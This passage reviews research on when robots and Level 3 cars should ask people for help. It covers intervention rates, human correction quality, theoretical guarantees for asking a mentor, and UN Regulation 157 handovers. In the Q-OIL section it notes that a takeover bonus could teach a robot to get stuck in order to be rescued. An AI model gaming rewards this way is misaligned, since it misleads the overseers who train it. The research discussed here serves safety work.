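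Asking questions helped when instructions were ambiguous. An earlier system that picks among planned movements without calibration raised the success rate on the cup task by 45 points for clear instructions, but only by 15 for ambiguous ones. Letting the robot ask questions added another 15 points. After the robot learned from the takeovers, success with ambiguous instructions rose by another 15 points on both physical tasks. Each type of instruction had only 20 trials, so a 15-point gain amounts to three trials.

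### Intervention rates over three rounds

Researchers have to follow a robot through several rounds of training to find out whether it needs less help as it learns. Yu and colleagues did this with ARMADA, a system in which several robots can share human operators. They gave an arm 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks: pouring marbles, hanging up a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. They then ran three rounds of trials and retrained the policy between rounds.

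ARMADA compares each run, as it happens, with the recorded demonstrations. If even the closest demonstration is too different, ARMADA raises an alarm. The arm then returns to an earlier position while a person puts the objects back, and the person takes control. So the person can still demonstrate how to hang up a mug after the robot knocks it over.

Over the three rounds, ARMADA's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points. With Sirius, an older method in which a person watches throughout and the training gives extra weight to corrections, it fell by 8.8 points. But ARMADA had more room to improve, because moving back and starting again raised its first-round rate. For example, a fall from 60% to 37% would be larger than one from 40% to 31%, but would still leave more work for people.

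The success rate is better evidence that the robot improved than the intervention rate, which would also fall if the robot just became worse at noticing problems. The success rate rose by an average of 25.9 points, more than four times the gain with Sirius.

Yu and colleagues report that the failure detector was nearly 95% accurate on average across the four tasks, but only 80% accurate on the mug task in a further comparison. It raised a false alarm when the arm took a long time to grasp a mug but eventually succeeded, and it was slow to detect some subtle early errors. Some failures continued after retraining because the robot couldn't detect how the mug was rotated or how deeply it was gripped, and corrections can't make up for that missing information.

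### Asking only when help is useful

A robot in trouble doesn't always benefit from asking for help, since the person may not know what to do either. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to consider both how well it would do alone and how much a person would help. They used data from 134 simulated missions and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The robot received rewards for exploring new ground and for requests that led to progress, and penalties for requests it didn't need.

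They then tested it with 20 people, each of whom supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring outdoors. The participants also had to check objects the robot detected, so they couldn't watch it constantly. Each person did one ten-minute session without alerts, one with the learned alerts, and one with alerts based on fixed rules, sent when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or found no new ground for 10 seconds.

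| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Share of alerts leading to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned alerts, the robot interrupted people less and explored more, so it probably wasn't just leaving problems unreported. But more than a third of the alerts didn't lead to useful help. The robot didn't learn during the sessions, so the experiment compares two ways of asking but doesn't show requests falling with experience.

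### How good are human corrections?

DAgger and HG-DAgger treat the person's action as correct. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this assumption with eight people experienced in steering robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how many steps the arm was from its goal.

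In the study, people tended to step in when progress stalled. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, but over the preceding steps it had stopped getting closer to the goal or had moved away from it. A model based on stalled progress identified about 61% of the real interventions, but fewer than one in five of the moments it flagged were real interventions. Participants had been told to step in if the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may partly explain the result.

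This delay makes an override hard to interpret. If the delivery robot takes a wrong turn and its supervisor steps in a minute later, the robot may be doing nothing wrong where the override happens. A competence-aware system, which assumes that people respond only to the current situation, could learn to avoid that place instead of the wrong turn.

The corrections were often poor. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, depending on the participant. On average, reaching the goal would take about 3.2 times as many steps with an action from a correction as with the best action, compared with 1.9 times for an action from an ordinary demonstration. In 30.1% of takeovers, the arm ended up further from the goal than it was when the person took control.

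People may do worse in a takeover because they start from an awkward position they didn't choose. But the scores measure only how quickly an action leads to the goal. Someone who slows the arm to avoid breaking a glass would score badly, and so might someone who grasps an object from the left when the reference policy prefers the right. The controls also limited how people could move the simulated arm, which may have made their corrections clumsier.

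A takeover is therefore decent evidence that something has gone wrong and a useful hint about where the robot should go next, but it's weak evidence that each of the person's movements was right. In simulations with a perfect corrector, HG-DAgger did about as well as more complicated methods. It fell behind them when the corrections were worse, because it copied the mistakes too.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, treats corrections as suggestions. The robot gets a small bonus for actions taken during a takeover, but its main reward comes from finishing the task. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus has less influence.

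In ordinary reinforcement learning, the bonus would also make the actions leading up to a takeover look valuable, so the robot might learn to get stuck in order to be rescued. To prevent this, Q-OIL evaluates those actions with a separate value estimate that ignores the bonus. On a task where a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of trials after 17 takeovers during training. A similar method without the bonus never completed the task, even after 36 takeovers.

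### Learning without new corrections

Robots can also learn from their own successes. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two-armed robots on five tasks, including assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. All the robots working on a task shared one policy, and the largest fleet had 96 robots.

The training began with demonstrations, followed by a version of HG-DAgger in which people took over to correct many robots. The researchers used takeovers only from successful trials, and discarded the first few actions of each takeover because people often hesitate or move abruptly when they take the controls.

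After that, nobody corrected the robots. When a robot failed, the software searched the fleet's successful trials for moments that resembled the lead-up to the failure, then gave those moments more weight in training. The average success rate was 36.3% after the demonstrations, 81.0% after the corrections and 97.3% after the robots had learned from their own experience. The researchers ran 120 trials per task on two robots that had contributed no training data. Nobody could step in to save a trial, so these success rates are stronger evidence of competence than a low intervention rate.

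Corrections became less useful as the fleet grew. With HG-DAgger, adding robots eventually stopped improving the results on two tasks and made them worse on stool assembly. The researchers suggest that people may not have been able to monitor and correct so many robots. The quality of human control could be another reason. Six operators who steered the robots through the same tasks had an average success rate 16.7 percentage points below that of the final policy. That puts the operators at about 81%, the same as the policy that had learned from corrections.

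Learning from experience worked better with more robots. On the phone-packing task, the success rate was 86.7% after training with 16 robots and 98.3% with 96 robots. With eight robots, the policy got worse on two tasks, perhaps because the fleet had too few successes to learn from.

Operators still reset the scene, recorded whether each trial had succeeded, and watched for safety problems. In one day, the 96 robots completed 9,834 trials, or about 24 a minute outside the lunch break. Counting only corrections would give a total of zero for that day, even though the fleet couldn't have run without its operators.

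### What a falling intervention rate can mean

An intervention rate can fall because the robot has improved, its work has become easier, or its supervisor is tired and misses more mistakes. Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 crossings a month, of which 200 are difficult. It makes a mistake on half of the difficult ones, and its supervisor catches 90% of these mistakes. The table shows the effect of changing one of these factors at a time.

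| | Mistakes | Interventions | Missed mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Robot makes half as many mistakes | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Half as many crossings are difficult | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Supervisor catches only 45% of mistakes | 100 | 45 | 55 |

The number of interventions can halve because the robot has improved, because a tired supervisor is missing its mistakes, or because its route has become easier. Counting the missed mistakes, for example by reviewing recordings, would reveal the tired supervisor but wouldn't distinguish a better robot from an easier route. To do that, the company would have to test the robot at the same difficult crossings before and after training.

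In the ARMADA experiment, Yu and colleagues matched the starting positions of the robot and the objects in every trial within a round, so neither method had easier trials. This and the higher success rate suggest that the robot really did improve. None of the experiments in this section measured whether supervisors missed more mistakes as they got tired, and Jiang and colleagues' ten-minute sessions were too short to provide much evidence about a full working shift.

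A robot that decides when to ask for help will ask less often if its failure detector becomes less sensitive, but the detector, like a tired supervisor, will then miss more failures. Yu and colleagues recalibrated the detector in ARMADA at the start of each round, so a change in sensitivity could explain some of the fall in ARMADA's intervention rate.

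## Can requests for help fade away without disaster?

Because a fall in requests can hide missed failures, some theorists look for rules for when a robot should ask for help, with a proof that requests become rare while the chance of a disaster stays small. A disaster here means any error that nobody can undo, such as hitting a pedestrian.

### Average risk and total risk

If the risk of disaster is 1 in 10,000 at each step, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one is about 37% (0.9999 to the power of 10,000). For a 99% chance, the risk per step would have to be about one in a million, and a run 100 times longer would need a risk 100 times lower for the same chance.

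Most learning theory sets an easier target. Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by its *regret*, the gap between its results and those of a good reference policy. They count the algorithm as successful if its regret per step approaches zero as the run gets longer, even if total regret keeps growing.

Suppose a robot makes 100 mistakes in a run of 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a run of a million steps. Its mistake rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, so by the usual standard it is learning well. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of being a disaster, the robot has a 37% chance of avoiding disaster in the shorter run and about a 1 in 23,000 chance in the longer one.

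The usual standard makes sense if the robot can make up for any mistake later. Theorists typically assume that no single step can do too much harm, that the robot starts afresh after each attempt, or that it can always get back to where it was. Some also judge the robot only by the choices still open to it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show the flaw in judging it this way with their "Heaven or Hell" problem, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Once a robot has picked the wrong action, nothing it does can change its reward, so none of its later choices count as mistakes.

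The robot can't solve this problem by being careful, because it can't tell the two actions apart without trying one. It needs information from somewhere else, such as a person who already knows the difference.

### A mentor and a measure of similarity

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) call this person a *mentor* in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, the robot observes its situation and either acts on its own or asks for help. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the robot does that.

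Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the probability of getting through that step without a disaster, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through the whole run. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and a is the robot's action, then

regret = Π μ(x, m(x)) − Π μ(x, a)

where μ is the payoff and Π means multiplying over all the steps. If the mentor would have had a 99% chance of avoiding disaster and the robot had 95%, the regret is 0.04.

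The robot never observes the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. After a safe crossing, for example, it can detect that no car hit it, but it can't determine whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a million.

For those answers to be useful elsewhere, Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. For any two situations x and x′,

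| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant. For example, suppose the delivery robot describes a crosswalk by the number of cars per minute, and L is 0.002. The mentor has told it to cross at four cars per minute. If it follows the same advice at five, its chance of avoiding disaster is at most 0.002 lower than if it had asked. At 20 cars per minute, the possible loss is 0.032, which is a good reason to ask again.

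Whether the assumption holds depends on how the robot describes its situation. The 2025 paper gives a medical example, in which spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size in millimetres would be a poor measure of similarity, and a better description would place the two spots further apart.

### Why asking less can be fatal

Plaut and colleagues want both the robot's total regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help to approach zero as the planned length of the run, T, increases. Their first theorem shows that, in general, the robot can't achieve both. For any algorithm that asks on a share of steps approaching zero, there are cases in which regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor would be certain to avoid disaster and the robot is almost certain to cause one.

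The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is right, and the robot can't learn from one section which action is right in the next. If it asks fewer questions than there are sections, it has to guess in most of them. Under local generalization, the right action can change only at a boundary between sections, where both actions must be equally safe, so a wrong guess in a narrow section does little harm.

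But the small risks from these mistakes add up. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the robot guesses in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. At 100 steps per section, that makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the robot's chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

The theorem holds even if the robot knows L and every situation it will face. But it is a worst-case result. The worst case is a mentor whose behaviour has no pattern that extends beyond a tiny section, and people who help robots across roads are more predictable than that.

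### When requests can fade

The second theorem covers more predictable mentors. The robot has to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. One such class is "cross if fewer than k cars pass per minute", with k unknown. The robot can infer many answers from one, because a mentor who crosses at ten cars per minute would also cross at five.

Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity in two ways. If the class has a finite *VC dimension*, a standard measure of how many patterns of behaviour it can produce, the theorem requires that no small group of situations comes up too often. If it has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter requirement, the situations can come in any order, even one chosen to make the robot fail. If k can be any number, the crossing rule meets only the VC requirement, because an opponent could keep choosing traffic levels close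 to the unknown cut-off.

Their algorithm works like this:

1. Give each candidate policy a weight, choose one at random in proportion to the weights, and find out which action it recommends.
2. Find the most similar past situation in which the mentor gave that same action as advice. If it is further away than a set threshold, ask the mentor.
3. Otherwise, take the recommended action.
4. On a random share of steps, ask anyway, and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor.

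A robot that is about to cross therefore needs a similar case in which the mentor crossed, not one in which the mentor waited.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the threshold limits the regret from each one. With one feature, such as traffic, and a million steps, the robot makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 · L to its regret. Its total regret is therefore about 0.01 · L, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. It asks about 100,000 questions, mostly as spot checks rather than in response to unfamiliar situations.

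Total risk can be lower in a longer run because the designers set the threshold for the length of run they have planned. For a longer run, they choose a smaller threshold, so the robot asks about smaller differences from the start. The number of questions still goes up, but more slowly than the number of steps.

### Robots that also have a job to do

A delivery robot that never leaves the depot would avoid every road accident, but it would deliver nothing. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the results to robots that also seek rewards, in a Markov decision process where some moves are irreversible and nobody resets the robot. Regret is now the reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, minus the robot's reward. If the robot drives into a canal on the second step, its regret includes all the reward the mentor would have earned afterwards.

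The proof splits this loss into two parts. The robot may choose worse actions than the mentor would in the same situation, or it may end up in worse situations than the mentor would have reached. The 2024 approach already limits the loss from worse actions. Its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, so Plaut and colleagues can also limit the loss from worse situations by picking payoffs that represent the chance of still reaching the situations the mentor would reach. They show that lost reward is at most T + 1 times the robot's regret in the version of the problem that only concerns avoiding disaster.

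Under the same conditions on the mentor's policy, lost reward grows no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of dimensions (roughly, the number of separate features that describe a situation). The bound on the number of questions has the same exponent. The table gives the result for a million steps, leaving out all other factors.

| Dimensions | Exponent | Bound, for lost reward or for questions | Share of steps |
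|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 32% |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 53% |

With one dimension, the share of steps that involve a question falls to 1% after 100 million steps, or about three years at one step per second. Reaching 1% with ten dimensions takes 10⁴⁴ steps.

The two bounds omit different factors. The bound on questions omits the greatest distance between any two situations, raised to the power n. If that distance is 2, the factor is 1,024 for ten dimensions, which makes the bound larger than the number of steps, so it guarantees nothing. The 2024 algorithm's bound on questions has a higher exponent, (4n+1)/(4n+2), which gives about 720,000 questions for ten dimensions, but its safety bound is slightly better.

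These are upper limits, so a real robot might need far fewer questions. The limits are high more because of the number of dimensions than because of the danger. In 2012, Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent for lost reward in a setting where every error was recoverable. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the robot a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking.

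### Pessimism instead of distance

A robot can also decide when to ask for help by taking a Bayesian approach, in which it updates the probabilities of possible explanations of the world as it gets new evidence. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers just enough of the most probable models of the world to cover, say, 95% of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. It asks its mentor for help if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

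Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause any event that has never happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

Suppose the delivery robot has never driven onto the campus lake. One possible model matches the real world exactly until the robot enters the lake, after which there is no reward ever again. Nothing the robot has seen can count against this model. As long as the robot takes it seriously, the worst-case value of entering the lake is zero, so the robot does something else or asks. If the model starts with probability w, and the agent considers models covering a share β of its belief, the probability that the robot never enters the lake uninvited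 is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

With w at 1 in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.9999999. A robot that pessimistic may also leave a harmless new footpath for the mentor to try. After the mentor has done something once, the theorem no longer rules out the robot doing it in worse conditions.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies similar caution to copying a person. The robot takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. For example, one model might predict that the person crosses with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1, while another predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The robot then crosses with probability 0.6, waits with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. It asks less as the models come to agree.

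In a simulated travel agency, the imitator chose restaurants for three clients, who left if the choices clearly didn't match their tastes. No client left in 20 runs of 32,768 steps each. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, which is 1.5% of steps but about 4% of recommendations, because on most steps no client wanted a restaurant.

This is far better than the theory guarantees. The theorem limits the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help, and with the simulation's settings that limit is above 10⁴². Cohen and colleagues also prove that events unlikely to happen when the person acts stay unlikely when the imitator acts, but this bound is weak too. For very rare events, squaring the probability that the person causes one reduces the bound by a factor of only about eight.

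The Bayesian methods need no measure of distance, and they allow the mentor's behaviour to change over time, whereas Plaut and colleagues assume a fixed policy. But the list of models must include the true one, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic for a human demonstrator. The calculations are also intractable in general, and Cohen and Hutter's results don't give the time the robot takes to reach the mentor's level. For an engineer, the approach of Plaut and colleagues is closer to usable, although they say their algorithm isn't ready for practice.

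### Which assumptions can a real robot meet?

All of these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor's own risk is 1 in 10,000 per step, a robot that matches the mentor perfectly has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues write that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the robot for that job. Careful staff could be that safe at a crosswalk, especially since the robot asks before it acts, rather than after something has gone wrong. But the guarantees also assume that the mentor's policy is fixed, which isn't true of a mentor who stops paying attention.

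The mentor must also answer before the robot has to act. A delivery robot can wait at the kerb, but a car already in the oncoming lane can't. Staffing costs matter too. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) argue that a human supervisor for every machine may be impractical. They study a robot that has no mentor but can always safely do nothing. The robot already has a policy that works in familiar situations, and must learn where else to use it.

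They prove that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, such a robot can face an infinite expected loss from trying the policy even once without checking how unfamiliar the situation is. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the robot can't learn safely and should always do nothing. Between these extremes, their algorithm tries the policy only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and its average regret approaches zero if the situations keep coming from the same source. A robot at the kerb might use this method while it waits for a reply, but it learns nothing from the crossings it declines.

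The hardest assumption to meet is a reliable measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested practical substitutes in a video game. They trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agent could ask a second program, trained on the new levels, what to do.

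Over 1,000 levels, asking for help improved the results with every method of deciding when to ask. But when the agent asked because it was uncertain about its next action, it mostly asked after it had run past the coin and reached the right-hand wall. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, and about as well as asking when a detector flagged unusual observations. A version trained on the new levels did much better than any of these, so the agent could have asked at more useful moments if it had known what to look for.

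Trinh and colleagues found signs that the agent's internal representation of the game didn't include the coin. During training it could succeed by always going right, so it didn't need to detect the coin. The delivery robot whose model leaves out visibility has the same problem. It measures no difference between a blind bend and a clear crossing, so it crosses without asking.

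## How can control pass to a person in time?

Asking a person for help works only if they can respond in time. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres in each second that its driver takes to look up from a phone. The car's designers have to decide how early it should ask, how it should check that the driver is ready, and what it should do if nobody responds.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives detailed rules for one kind of Level 3 car, which keeps itself in its lane on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate the two directions of traffic. The original 2021 rules let such a car drive itself at up to 60 km/h, which made it mainly a traffic jam assistant, according to *ALKS*, a guide from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. The version in force since January 2023 allows lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h.

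### The steps of a handover

Suppose a car is driving itself towards some roadworks it can't handle. Under the regulation, the handover goes like this:

1. The car detects a limit ahead. Some limits are planned, such as the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway. Others are unplanned, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings.
2. It issues a *transition demand*, which tells the driver to take over. For an unplanned event or a fault, it must do this as soon as it detects the problem. The demand combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and the car's own screens stop showing anything unrelated to driving.
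3. It gives the driver time and keeps driving, though it may slow down. Within four seconds it must make the warning stronger and include one that the driver can feel.
4. It checks that the driver is holding the wheel and is attentive, which it judges from the direction of their gaze or head.
5. It treats the driver's grip on the wheel as acceptance if the driver passes that check. A driver who holds the wheel and also steers, brakes or accelerates firmly enough can take over too.
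6. It releases control and signals that it has done so.
7. If the driver doesn't respond, it starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, its fallback, no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, on the hard shoulder if it can change lanes safely and otherwise in its own lane.

After a severe failure, the car may start the last step immediately.

The car also has to keep checking throughout the drive that the driver is able to respond. It must detect at least two signs of this from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement. If it doesn't, it warns the driver at once, and it must issue a transition demand if the warning goes on for 15 seconds. This check should catch a driver who has fallen asleep, but a driver who is watching a film can pass it.

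### Ten seconds is about 360 metres

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 361 metres in the ten seconds before it can start its fallback. It should then brake at no more than 4 m/s², except briefly or after a severe failure. The table shows the distances if the car doesn't slow down while it waits.

| At 130 km/h | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Transition demand to earliest start of the fallback | 10 s | 361 m |
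| Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² | 9 s | 163 m |
| Total | 19 s | 524 m |
| Minimum range of the forward sensors | 4.2 s | 150 m |

For a planned event such as an exit, the car has to prompt the driver early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver never responds. At full speed, that means prompting the driver more than half a kilometre before the exit.

If the car's sensors detect a broken-down lorry at 150 metres, the car would reach it in about four seconds, so it can't give the driver ten seconds' notice and has to brake for the lorry itself. The regulation bases the 150-metre minimum on braking at 5 m/s², which stops the car in about 130 metres, and requires the car to lower its top speed when rain or a slippery road makes this impossible. The ten-second wait is therefore reasonable only because the car can still avoid a collision in that time.

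### New global rules and a shrinking market

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems, the first international one according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles.

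A parallel set of global technical rules requires virtual, track and road tests, then monitoring of vehicles in use, according to the proposal summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation's advocacy director says the new rules begin an evolving framework and do not definitively validate the technology. The Council of the EU says the proposals before the June meeting also included changes to Regulation 157.

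Few drivers will use a Level 3 handover soon, because BMW is dropping the feature from its updated 7 Series and analysts expect Mercedes-Benz to follow. But research on takeovers also matters for Level 2 cars, whose drivers may have to step in without warning.

### Why hands arrive before understanding

A driver can grab the wheel almost by reflex. Understanding the scene takes longer, because the driver must check the road ahead and then the mirrors, judge other cars' speed, and work out why the car needs help.

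Researchers define the start of manual driving in two ways, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026). Some use the first physical sign of readiness, such as a hand on the wheel or a press of a button. Others use the first deliberate steering or braking. Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition, partly because the time drivers need to get physically ready varies little between situations. However, a driver who steers deliberately still may not have noticed a car in the next lane.

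Research on curves suggests that drivers taking over from automation can need several seconds after gripping the wheel to understand the road, though it doesn't measure that delay directly. Zilberstein cites evidence that drivers don't slow down enough for a curve unless they scan across it about five to eight seconds before they approach it. At 90 km/h, that is 125 to 200 metres away. A driver who takes the wheel three seconds before the curve has missed the time for that scan.

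The attentiveness check in Regulation 157 only partly closes this gap, because a driver who grips the wheel and looks at the road can pass it before they understand the traffic. Braking while holding the wheel also lets a driver take control without passing the check. That exception is sensible, because a driver who has spotted a child on the road shouldn't have to wait for a camera to confirm that they are paying attention.

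### How long do drivers take?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments measured the time from a request, or from an event that called for action, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 mean times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

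The longest mean came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so those drivers weren't necessarily slow. Drivers with more time use some of it to check the mirrors or adjust their seats. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish how fast drivers can take over from how fast they want to. The table shows how much the mean time changed when experimenters varied one condition.

| Change in the experiment | Effect on mean takeover time |
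|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert | +1.19 s\* |
| Sound, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s\* |

\* Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers take longer to resume control after handheld tasks than after hands-free ones, which suggests that much of the delay is physical, since they have to put the device down and move their arms. Regulation 157 requires the car to switch off films on its own screens, but the driver may still be holding a phone.

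A driver on the road may need more or less than 2.72 seconds. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Most had participants take over more than once, and practice alone shortens the takeover by about a second. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in which the means for four manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They also warn that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

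An average also hides the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), both members of the 2019 team, point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer mean times had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. The distributions usually have a long tail of slow responses.

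Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long right tail, with an invented median of 2.5 seconds and a mean of about 2.8. About one takeover in 12 would take longer than five seconds, and one in 360 longer than ten. In 10,000 handovers, about 28 drivers would miss the ten-second limit, so normal operation has to include a fallback that works.

### Taking over quickly but driving badly

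The 2019 analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, but not how well they drove afterwards. An experiment with sleeping drivers, *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025), shows why the quality of their driving matters. It tested 24 people in a simulator in the evening, after they had slept about four hours the night before. They had chances to nap for 20, 40 and 60 minutes while the car drove itself. An alarm then gave them up to 30 seconds to take over with a button, and they drove on into a town.

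People who woke from deeper sleep made more driving errors than people who were already awake, although their takeover times weren't significantly longer. Their heart rates rose, which Tomzig and colleagues suggest was a sign of stress, but their brains still showed the slow activity typical of sleep. A car that measured only how fast drivers pressed the button, or only their heart rate, could have classified them as fit to drive.

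The experiment was small, and the participants took over on a straight, empty road. But pilots have had the same problem. In 2011, an Air Canada first officer returned to duty less than a minute after waking from a nap, and seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed. The incident report named *sleep inertia*, the groggy period after waking, as the main cause. Aviation guidelines recommend waiting 15 to 20 minutes after a nap. A car on a motorway can't wait nearly that long for its driver, so if the driver is in deep sleep, stopping safely is a better plan than sounding a louder alarm.

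### Should every driver get the same amount of time?

Two earlier reviews, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over and that ten seconds seems adequate. Some newer experiments give drivers less than ten seconds. In *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, drivers at 90 km/h had four or eight seconds to take over and merge into the next lane before roadworks. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, drivers had five seconds after watching videos or sending messages. The experimenters stopped the clock when the driver pressed a button, so they timed the reaction but not the driving that followed.

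According to Liang and colleagues, results improve once the time budget exceeds the time the driver needs, but get worse if it is much too long. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need in this situation and adds a buffer. If the car predicts four seconds for an alert driver and seven for one holding a tablet, a three-second buffer gives budgets of seven and ten seconds. They say the idea needs more research.

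*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment at TU Delft on this idea. Drivers faced three levels of traffic, from an empty road to 20 vehicles per kilometre, while doing memory tasks at three levels of difficulty. The request to take over came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. Predictions based on such short drives could be too optimistic, because a real motorway drive might last an hour before the first request, and in the 2019 analysis drivers who could anticipate a request responded about half a second faster.

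An adaptive time budget also requires the car to know early enough that the driver will have to take over. If the car knows about an exit from its map, it can ask a slow driver earlier. But it can't detect a fallen load any earlier for a tired driver, so if the driver needs more time than is left, the car has to slow down or stop by itself.

### Planning when and how to alert the driver

A car that plans its handovers in advance can avoid some difficult ones. Wray and colleagues split this planning into two levels. The upper level chooses a route and the places along it where control should change hands, and the lower level handles each handover second by second.

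In the upper level, the state includes who is in control as well as where the car is. An action consists of a driving action and the planner's choice of who should be in control next. Let T be the probability that the current controller's action leads from s to s′, and let ρ be the probability that the attempted transfer leaves actor a′ in control. The probability of reaching s′ with a′ in control is then

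T(s, s′) · ρ(a′)

The current controller keeps driving during an attempt to transfer control, and the attempt can fail. A state is live only if whoever is in control can handle that road. A car driving itself onto a road it can't handle is therefore at a dead end, even if its driver could handle the road easily.

The lower level supplies ρ. The car can't observe the driver's attention directly, so this level has to work with uncertainty about the driver. Wray and colleagues use a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the planner keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. The states include the time left, the last message and the driver's condition. The actions are increasingly insistent messages to the driver and an abort action that pulls the car over. The planner also accounts for the annoyance that too many messages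 cause.

Suppose a car estimates a 50% chance that its driver is attentive. Its camera reports "eyes on the road" 90% of the time if the driver is attentive and 20% of the time if not. After one such report, the probability rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. After a second independent report, it is just over 95%. If the designers require 95%, the car shouldn't release control after the first report. It should send another message and check again, or pull over if it is running out of time.

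The car can use these estimates to choose a route. Suppose one route takes 20 minutes but needs a handover, and a failed handover adds a 10-minute stop. Another takes 25 minutes, and the car can drive all of it alone. If the handover has an 80% chance of success, the first route takes 22 minutes on average, so the car should choose it. If the driver is tired and the chance is only 40%, the average rises to 26 minutes, and the car should take the longer route and let the driver rest.

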